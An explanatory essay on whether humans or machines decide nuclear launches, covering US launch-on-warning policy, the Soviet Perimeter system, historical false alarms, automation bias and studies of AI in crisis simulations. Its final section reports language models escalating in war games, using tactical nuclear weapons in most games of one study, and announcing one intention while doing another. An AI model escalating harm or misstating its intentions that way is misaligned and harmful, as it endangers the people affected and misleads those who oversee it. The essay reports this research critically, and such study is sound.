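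Brown, who had become defence secretary by then, supported the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. The option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, on 1 October 1979. At first it used only Minuteman missiles, but planners added bombers and submarines in the 1980s. The Joint Chiefs' definition specified "execution by National Command Authorities" after a warning and before the first impact, so the option required the president's order.

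Odom, a lieutenant colonel on President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff, asked his superior to have the option cancelled. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the ICBMs were really under attack. He argued that many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and might still provoke a major response. If the president then ordered a larger strike, the explosions from the first one would destroy many of the American warheads that followed. Odom did not object to any loss of human control. His superior probably never passed the memo on.

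Reagan's directive NSDD-13 did not specifically ban automatic launch, though it is easily mistaken for such a ban. It made it US policy not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do. A missile launch is irrevocable whether a president or a computer orders it, because the missile cannot be called back. The directive also required the Air Force to be ready to launch bombers on warning, because bombers could be called back. The Planning Board had drawn the same distinction between bombers and missiles in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, the directive seemed to forbid launching ICBMs on warning but did not rule out the launch-under-attack option already in the war plan.

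The strongest pressure to automate came from a Pentagon report in mid-1981. In one of its scenarios, there were only 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve command and communications, much as the 1978 analysts had looked for another person to make the decision if the president was lost.

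This is good evidence that American officials assumed a human would give the launch order, but weaker evidence that they refused to automate it, because these documents contain no proposal to do so. An open American call for an automatic system came in 2019, long after the Cold War. An explicit Cold War proposal may still turn up, since some military records may remain secret and censors removed most of a Carter-era critique of launch on warning as "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective". The available records show that officials explicitly refused to launch on warning for a time and later adopted it as an option for the president, but they never seem to have seriously considered removing the president from the decision.

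### Why critics called it automatic

Outside the government, people often described launch on warning as a decision by machines. Schaefer wrote that it would leave the decision "entirely to machines", but explained that the version most often considered would let the president say yes or no. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, told an interviewer that it amounted to handing over the decision to start a world war. Randall Forsberg, a leading arms control advocate, instead thought that nobody would ever build a fully automatic system, but that procedures would become smooth enough to launch missiles during an attack.

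Forsberg's forecast fits the record better, but the critics had a point about the quality of the decision. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, objected to a "preprogrammed President" who would have to decide on impossibly short notice. Such a president would still have to approve the launch, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale, so the remedy would be more time or better information.

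### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took the complaint to court. With the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984 because it raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches of government. Johnson appealed.

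According to the transcript of the appeal hearing (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that launching on warning in peacetime would start a war without the declaration that only Congress can make. She also argued that it would hand the president's power to wage war to a computer and take away the president's discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could cure the problem by approving the policy, she replied that this would answer only the argument about declaring war. Her argument about the computer therefore implied a constitutional limit on automation that Congress could not lift.

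Johnson's own definition of launch on warning weakened that claim. It covered any procedure under which missiles might be launched after an electronic warning but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. That would include a launch that a president ordered after questioning the generals for ten minutes, even though no computer had made the decision. One judge nevertheless summarised the theory as turning the decision over to a computer with no human involved. John Penrose, the government's lawyer, said he was not sure that was the theory.

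Penrose did not defend launch on warning on its merits. He said the issue was whether the courts should consider it at all, not whether it was the dumbest idea since *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that it was a military and diplomatic matter, and that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. He added that a missile from a submarine near Washington could land within three minutes, and that Johnson's theory would stop the government from preparing a response.

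The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times column *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy. Launch under attack had by then been in the war plan for six years, but the plan was secret.

The dispute returned to the same court, and Judge Beezer wrote its opinion in 1988. According to a list of citations on the Syfert website, another federal court cited that opinion in 2015 alongside a ruling that opponents of nuclear testing could not sue over a danger they shared with all mankind. Johnson therefore probably lost because he faced no greater threat than everyone else. If so, neither appeal settled whether a president may let a computer decide to launch.

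## Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

Soviet engineers proposed a system that could launch missiles without a human order, an idea that does not appear in the American records from the Cold War. One of the engineers later said that his team had designed a trigger that would order retaliation by itself, and that his superiors had approved it before the chief of the General Staff rejected it. Perimeter, the system that entered service in 1985, could also retaliate after the Soviet leaders were dead, but by most accounts it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

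Soviet planners wanted Perimeter because their strategy depended on a launch order reaching the missiles. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a high-level commission in the late 1960s recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating with the missiles that survived. Those missiles would be useless if the leaders died before giving the order, or if the order could not reach the silos. The Pershing II missiles that the United States deployed in Western Europe in the 1980s increased this worry. Soviet leaders thought the missiles could destroy Moscow in six minutes, according to *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot), a history essay that relies heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Work on Perimeter had begun in 1974, so the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for it.

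### From warning to launch

Podvig writes that in peacetime Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, an officer at the General Staff set up a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used their portable terminals to send a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate.

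The preliminary command also covered the possibility that the leaders would die before they could decide. It authorised a reserve command post to send the launch order if nuclear explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's command centre had gone silent. Sensors monitored for the explosions. According to *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Buchanan and Imbrie's book on AI and war, the system stayed dormant as long as the links to the General Staff worked. If the links were dead, authority passed to duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. The officers could retaliate by firing command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Those missiles could then launch from their silos even if their crews were dead.

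Once Perimeter was on, the leaders were on the loop, because the system could proceed only if they fell out of contact. The duty officers were in the loop, because nothing would launch until they acted. Their role is the main difference between Perimeter and an automatic launch system, but the evidence for it is weaker than for any other step.

Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews and memoirs. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected some of the earliest interviews for the Pentagon, including those with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, and Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer. Hoffman's book came later, as did the journalist Nicholas Thompson's interviews, reported in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). Podvig and Hoffman both draw on Valery Yarynich,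 one of the system's designers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

| Step | Person or machine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders switch the system on in a crisis | Person | Strong: Korobushin, Hoffman and Podvig agree |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions | Machine | Strong: Korobushin and Surikov both describe the sensors, with slightly different lists |
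| The system or its operators confirm that the leaders are out of contact | Unclear | Fair: Surikov mentions it, but fuller accounts lean on Yarynich |
| Duty officers decide whether to launch | Person, in most accounts | Weak: Hoffman describes three officers, Thompson one and Korobushin none |
| Command rockets broadcast the launch orders | Machine | Strong: Korobushin, Surikov, Hoffman and Podvig all describe them |

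The figure of one officer comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of Thompson's article. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have had.

### The automatic version

In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone. It would respond to a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin said the system was off and that Russia would turn it on only in a crisis.

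Nine months later Surikov contradicted him. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, using seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had both approved it. Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted. Hines and colleagues identify that general as Korobushin, who had told Hines that the automatic system existed. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

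Surikov's version is more believable because he was describing the failure of his own project, which people seldom invent. Podvig also reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s describe an automatic mode that the leaders could have switched on during a "threatening period". The leaders would have told the enemy that it was active, presumably to discourage an attack on Moscow. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated that way.

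The name may have caused some of the confusion. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former party defence official Vitalii Kataev, describes the "Dead Hand" as one of two triggers for the command rockets. The rockets could therefore have been real while the automatic trigger existed only as a design. This does not explain Korobushin's statement, since he should have known the difference. Kataev also took part in Korobushin's interview, and the notes record no objection from him.

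Nobody has documented why Akhromeev said no, and Surikov gave no reason. The usual explanation is that the Soviets thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision, but it comes from popular accounts such as a Daily Kos (2009) post that seems to retell Hoffman. That explanation is plausible, but the documents Podvig describes could also fit a leadership that did not want to give up control.

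Even so, this is better evidence of deliberate restraint than anything in the American record. Someone proposed automation, senior officials backed it, and the country's top military officer refused it. The only doubt is whether the trigger would have worked, since Surikov's team never got to build it. The Soviets placed an autonomy cap on a single step and automated much of what surrounded it. They also kept the arrangement secret, so no foreign government could have checked whether they respected the cap.

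### Perimeter today

Russia probably still has Perimeter. Buchanan and Imbrie report that the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has said the system is working and engineers have improved it, but gave no technical details. According to The Moscow Times (2020), President Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems however modern they already were. Neither statement makes clear whether duty officers still make the final decision.

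Western analysts do not always distinguish a fully automatic system from one with officers in a bunker. RAND calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership, and treats a false signal from it as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war. That description fits both kinds of system, because the officers would also be acting without the national leadership. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures are probably the same as the Soviet ones, although its published doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020.

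### Did it reduce the pressure to launch early?

People who worked on Perimeter defended it as a way to avoid a hasty launch. Hoffman explained that a Soviet leader unsure whether a warning was real would otherwise have to choose between launching at once and perhaps never being able to launch. With Perimeter, the leader could hand the decision to someone else and wait. A former rocket forces colonel, whom Buchanan and Imbrie quote, called the system "very, very nice" because it removed that responsibility from politicians and generals.

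The argument assumes that Soviet leaders were under pressure to launch early, but sources disagree about this. Beudot writes that Soviet policy before Perimeter was to launch on warning. Podvig says planners had considered this and rejected it, partly because Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough. He also thinks Soviet leaders did not face a choice between using their missiles and losing them. He cites one Soviet document's assumption that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

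Korobushin and Surikov describe a much more nervous leadership. Surikov said the well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. Korobushin denied any plan for a first strike but said planners had built the force to launch while American missiles were still in flight. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still launch in time, because the order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds and the missiles could fire within 60 seconds.

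Perimeter could have relieved only part of this pressure because it protected the launch order but not the missiles. A leader who feared being killed had less reason to hurry once someone else could retaliate, but one who feared losing the silos would still have wanted to launch before the warheads landed. The designers' claim is therefore reasonable for an attack on Moscow but weak for an attack on the missile fields. None of these accounts describes a leader who decided to wait because Perimeter existed.

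Waiting also carried a risk. Podvig notes that leaders could send the preliminary command fairly readily because it was not a launch order, so a false alarm might be enough to activate the system. A false alarm alone could not meet the other conditions, but a single warhead that hit Moscow by accident could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. Podvig reports that surviving leaders might have treated a lone explosion as an accident and not retaliated. If the leaders were dead, only the duty officers could have made that judgement.

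Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally launch if its short checklist was complete. But Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought the officers might refuse, since retaliating would have little point if half the globe was already gone.

### The American rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* traces the Emergency Rocket Communications System to 1963, when the Air Force put a radio transmitter on a small rocket. From 1968 the system used modified Minuteman II missiles instead. If an attack destroyed the normal communication links, the rocket would fly over the missile fields broadcasting a launch code. The Air Force retired the system after President George H. W. Bush ended the round-the-clock nuclear alert in 1991.

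The American rockets worked much like Perimeter's, but a person had to decide to send them, and no sensor could change who held the authority to launch. The closest American equivalent to Perimeter's transfer of launch authority was predelegation.

One feature of today's Minuteman force resembles Perimeter. Every six hours, launch crews must answer a prompt by sending the missiles a "stand-down" message. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the missiles begin listening for a launch command from an aircraft. Other launch centres can also answer the prompt, and the missiles still need a valid code from a person. As in most accounts of Perimeter, a missed response changes who can launch the missiles but does not launch them automatically.

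### Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, retired officers working at research and teaching institutions, proposed an American dead hand in the online journal War on the Rocks, where they later restated the proposal. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave the United States much less time to respond to a first strike. They argued that an enemy might therefore hope to destroy the command system before the president could retaliate, which would weaken deterrence. They concluded that the country might need an automated response system based on AI, an idea they said "might seem unfathomable".

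If they meant a system that launches with no human order at the time, they were asking for more than the Soviets probably built. A system closer to Perimeter would instead raise the question of which officers should receive the authority to launch, and on what evidence.

Critics responded immediately. The War Zone's article notes that an enemy who destroyed Washington would still face the ballistic missile submarines that form the core of the American ability to retaliate. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation between former officials, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy at the White House, said that the government had already planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, so removing the human decision would add substantial risk for little benefit. He thought Russia had automated more because it did not trust its people to use the weapons, whereas the United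 States was confident its crews would follow orders.

Lowther and McGiffin worried that the launch order would never be sent. Planning for the loss of the leadership addresses that worry, as long as enough weapons survive, but McGuire's point about loyal crews does not. McGuire doubted that large submarines could stay hidden for even the next five to ten years, while his fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, did not think anyone was close to finding them. If McGuire is right, the case for hurrying the decision will get stronger, although automation would not make the submarines any harder to find.

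Other objections concern whether the machine would work. Schwartz and Horowitz note that engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on. An enemy might also hack it to prevent retaliation or cause a launch. The Soviets had already built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and it gave biased results because they fed it information that confirmed their suspicions. Nearly all researchers who favour using AI elsewhere in NC3 still want people to decide whether to launch.

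### Do automated threats work better?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a country invades its neighbour and threatens anyone who intervenes. Handing the decision to a machine that would not hesitate might make this threat more credible too, much like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

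To test this, they asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft. They then read one of two versions of an explicit threat to launch a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. In one version, Putin would make the decision himself. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch the strike automatically, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on.

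The researchers ran the experiment three times, on samples of the British public in September 2023 and February 2024 and on members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the last two runs, they removed the sentences saying outright that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
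|---|---|---|---|
| Did respondents think Russia more likely to carry it out? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Were they less willing to defy it? | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did they expect more accidental nuclear use? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would make the decision, but their answers are also the hardest to explain. Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about what a computer would do, or may have thought it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down. Neither explanation has been tested. The effect was also small on the original seven-point scale,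 at 0.18 points.

In their later magazine article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote simply that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility does not hold for the MPs. The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real leader might lack that advantage, and an enemy who doubted the system was on would have less reason to be afraid. The Soviet Union did not explain its retaliation procedures to the United States, so Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to frighten American ones.

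Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia in the experiments. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. An automated threat did not provoke significantly worse reactions of this kind than an explicit threat from Putin himself, but it did make the public more afraid of an accident. Although that fear might persuade an opponent to back down, it would also give a leader who shared it a good reason not to switch the system on.

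## False alarms and what human judgment added

As far as outsiders know, no crisis has left the launch decision to Perimeter's duty officers, so Yarynich's "last layer of sanity" is untested. False alarms have tested the officers who judge, much earlier in the process, whether a warning is real. The table below covers the five best-known cases.

| Alarm | What the equipment reported | Who doubted it, and why | Human steps left before a launch |
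|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, 5 October 1960 | Objects that looked like a possible missile attack | American commanders: the computers predicted no impact points | At least two: a launch decision and the crews |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Officers at several command posts: satellites and radars showed nothing | Four: a conference with the president, the president's choice, the launch message and the crews |
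| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Duty officers: the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense | The same four |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Stanislav Petrov: too few missiles for a first strike | At least three: the General Staff, the leaders and the crews |
| Russian radar, 25 January 1995 | One rocket, which was real | Warning officers: its path led away from Russia | At least two: the leaders' order and the crews |

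### Moon echoes over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of long-range radars, opened its first station at Thule in Greenland on 30 September 1960. Five days later the radar picked up echoes from the Moon that looked like a possible missile threat. According to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering so that the Moon would not cause another false alarm.

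Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers ready on runways across the continent. In another version, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. If that story is true, the officer used information that radar could not have supplied, though the official history suggests that commanders could have dismissed the alarm without it.

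### Test data and a faulty chip at NORAD

By 1979 the United States had a formal procedure for doubtful warnings. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of conference call in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at the data. If they saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, included the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980.

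At the lowest level, there were 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 for natural phenomena that looked like a launch or for changes to the sensors, and another 78 for detections that might have threatened North America.

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computer and appeared on screens at several command posts. A National Security Archive headline puts the number at 1,400 missiles. In an explanation that Odom forwarded to the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), defence secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed contradictions within a minute. For example, the NORAD screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars watching for such missiles were working normally and detected none. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

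By then ten fighters were taking off, and so was the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was much closer to the event, though he was also defending his own department.

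Early reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The 1980 alarms had a simpler cause, a failing chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines, using the same format as a real warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The first false warning, on 28 May, lasted only six seconds, too short to set off an alert. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and its crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. According to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile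 Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's screen showed nothing for another twelve minutes. It then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

The officers had good reasons not to believe the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence did not look like a plausible attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's screen, which received its data by another route, never showed a threat.

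The response to this alarm is some of the best evidence for human judgement. After 3 June, engineers installed software to stop the same fault from sending out false data. When the fault returned on 6 June, the software failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officers recognised the error within minutes by noticing that the screens disagreed with the sensors.

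Hart and Goldwater still found an "air of confusion" after the officers had identified the error. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

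Petrov explained his reasons to the journalist David Hoffman in 1999. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile plumes. Ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack at first, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon, but they later detected nothing.

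Petrov could not launch anything himself, though he is often called the man who saved the world. Under Soviet procedures, the General Staff and the country's leaders would have had to act before any crew could launch. If Petrov had reported the attack as real, he would have alarmed people at a tense time, weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. But several others would have had to make the same mistake, and the radars, which showed no missiles, would have given them a reason to stop.

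The decision also depended on who was on shift. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Requiring a human decision does not ensure that whoever is on duty will judge an alarm as Petrov did.

### The Norwegian rocket

In 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket's early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.

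The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his portable command terminal for the first time. Within minutes officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how serious the incident was, since Yeltsin may have wanted to show that Russia was still a nuclear power while its army was doing badly in Chechnya. In either case, the alarm arose because someone had failed to pass on a letter, and other people had to correct it by looking more closely at the radar data.

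### How much one alarm is worth

The earlier calculation of how often an alarm is true also works with yearly rates. If real attacks occur at a rate of $r$ per year and false alarms at a rate of $c$, the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$p = \frac{r}{r + c}$$

Suppose a sensor never misses an attack, and there is on average one real attack every 1,000 years and one false alarm a year. The probability $p$ that an alarm is real is then 0.001/1.001, or about one in 1,000.

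A second sensor helps enormously if it fails independently. Suppose that each sensor gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. For both to be wrong together, one false alarm has to begin within ten minutes of the other. The rate at which this happens is roughly

$$c = 2f^2d$$

where $f$ is each sensor's yearly rate of false alarms and $d$ is the length of an alarm in years. Ten minutes is about 0.000019 of a year, so both sensors would be wrong together about once in 26,000 years. If some of the false alarms come from a fault that affects both sensors, however, most of this benefit disappears.

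| Arrangement | False alarms that look confirmed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | One a year | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | One in about 26,000 years | 96% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms from a shared fault | About one in 100 years | 9% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms from a shared fault | About one in 10 years | 1% |

In the failures of 1979 and 1980, one computer system sent the same false data to several command posts, so matching screens would not have confirmed an attack. Satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to the command posts, and officers avoided being misled by comparing the computer's output with its supposed source.

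These inputs are guesses, especially the rate of real attacks, because there has never been a real attack. The rate of false alarms depends on what counts as one. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or one every two and a half years, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences in the nine months from October 1979.

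The chance of a real attack also changes with politics. If a crisis raised it to 1% a day, an alarm from the single sensor in this example would have a nearly 80% chance of being real. The officers' knowledge of the political situation is therefore their most valuable contribution in quiet times, but their most dangerous one in a crisis, when everyone expects an attack. Petrov later put the odds that his alarm was real at about fifty-fifty, far above what the calculation gives for a quiet year.

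### Did people save the day?

Nobody can know how often human judgement would fail, because the record contains only alarms that ended well. A disastrous failure would probably have left no one to report it. Brzezinski's seven alarms and the auditors' five make twelve, although the two lists may not use the same definition. If each alarm had a 22% chance of causing a nuclear launch, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none of the twelve did. The real risk was surely much lower because so many steps remained before a launch, but the record alone cannot show that.

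A machine might have done as well in some of these cases. It would not have launched in 1979, 1980 or 1983 if it had required satellites and radars to agree, but it would have launched in both 1979 and 1980 if it had acted on NORAD's messages. The case for humans is therefore strongest for faults that the designers did not foresee. Brown made much the same point to Carter, warning that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert and asking him to keep relying on the "human element".

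People caused some of the trouble too. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. The Air Force later spent $16 million on one. In March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), an operator in Australia set a switch wrong and sent out test data as real. The error did no harm because the testers had told everyone about the test beforehand.

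People can also believe a false alarm. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was about to call Carter when a third call told him that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball places them in June 1980, so the details are uncertain.

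The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a similar false alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon's duty officer considered escalating to a call with Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

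The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials learned too little from these alarms because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the system's design. He points out that the same false alarm could have been much more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

Outside nuclear command, people have misread correct data with fatal results. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They thought they were under attack and interpreted the data accordingly.

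### Experiments on automation bias

Warning officers doubted their computers, but people in experiments often do not. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch several gauges in a simple simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to important events and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always accurate.

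Like NORAD's officers, the students had a reliable source to check the computer against, but most of them did not use it. However, they were beginners with nothing at stake, while the officers had dealt with dozens of doubtful detections a year. People get little practice at disagreeing with an aid that is almost always right. Better warning software could therefore reduce false alarms while making officers more likely to believe the ones that remain.

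Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short training course meant to prevent over-reliance on AI might therefore cause it.

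### The Soviet model of an American attack

Automation can also mislead leaders before any alarm, by changing how likely they think an attack is. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in 1981 that their main objective was "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". Moscow told KGB officers in Western capitals to look for signs such as lights burning late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said his colleagues reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them, though they did not believe in the threat.

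The VRYAN computer program took in information of this kind. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. According to the review, the program compared Soviet power with an American score fixed at 100. Analysts regarded 60 as a safe minimum, and by 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

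The program did not control any weapons, and a human would still have made every decision. But it turned its operators' pessimism into a number that looked objective, and a leader who believed the number would have been more likely to believe an alarm. Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders really were, and nobody has shown that VRYAN changed any particular decision.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

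In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. They had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day each copy chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack.

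All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict. In that scenario, the average escalation score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare. They were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions safely, and one of its outputs gave a desire for world peace as the reason for an attack.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models then simulated the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

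Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and do something else. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or made a major concession, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

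The 95% figure counts games, so a long game is included even if only one battlefield weapon was used. Payne's simulation gave the models a detailed ladder of nuclear options and included accidents that could make an action more severe than the one the model chose. With 21 games and no human players, the study cannot show that the models were more reckless than people would have been under the same rules. The models may have treated the crisis as a story, in which a nuclear exchange is a likely ending, or as a game they were supposed to win.

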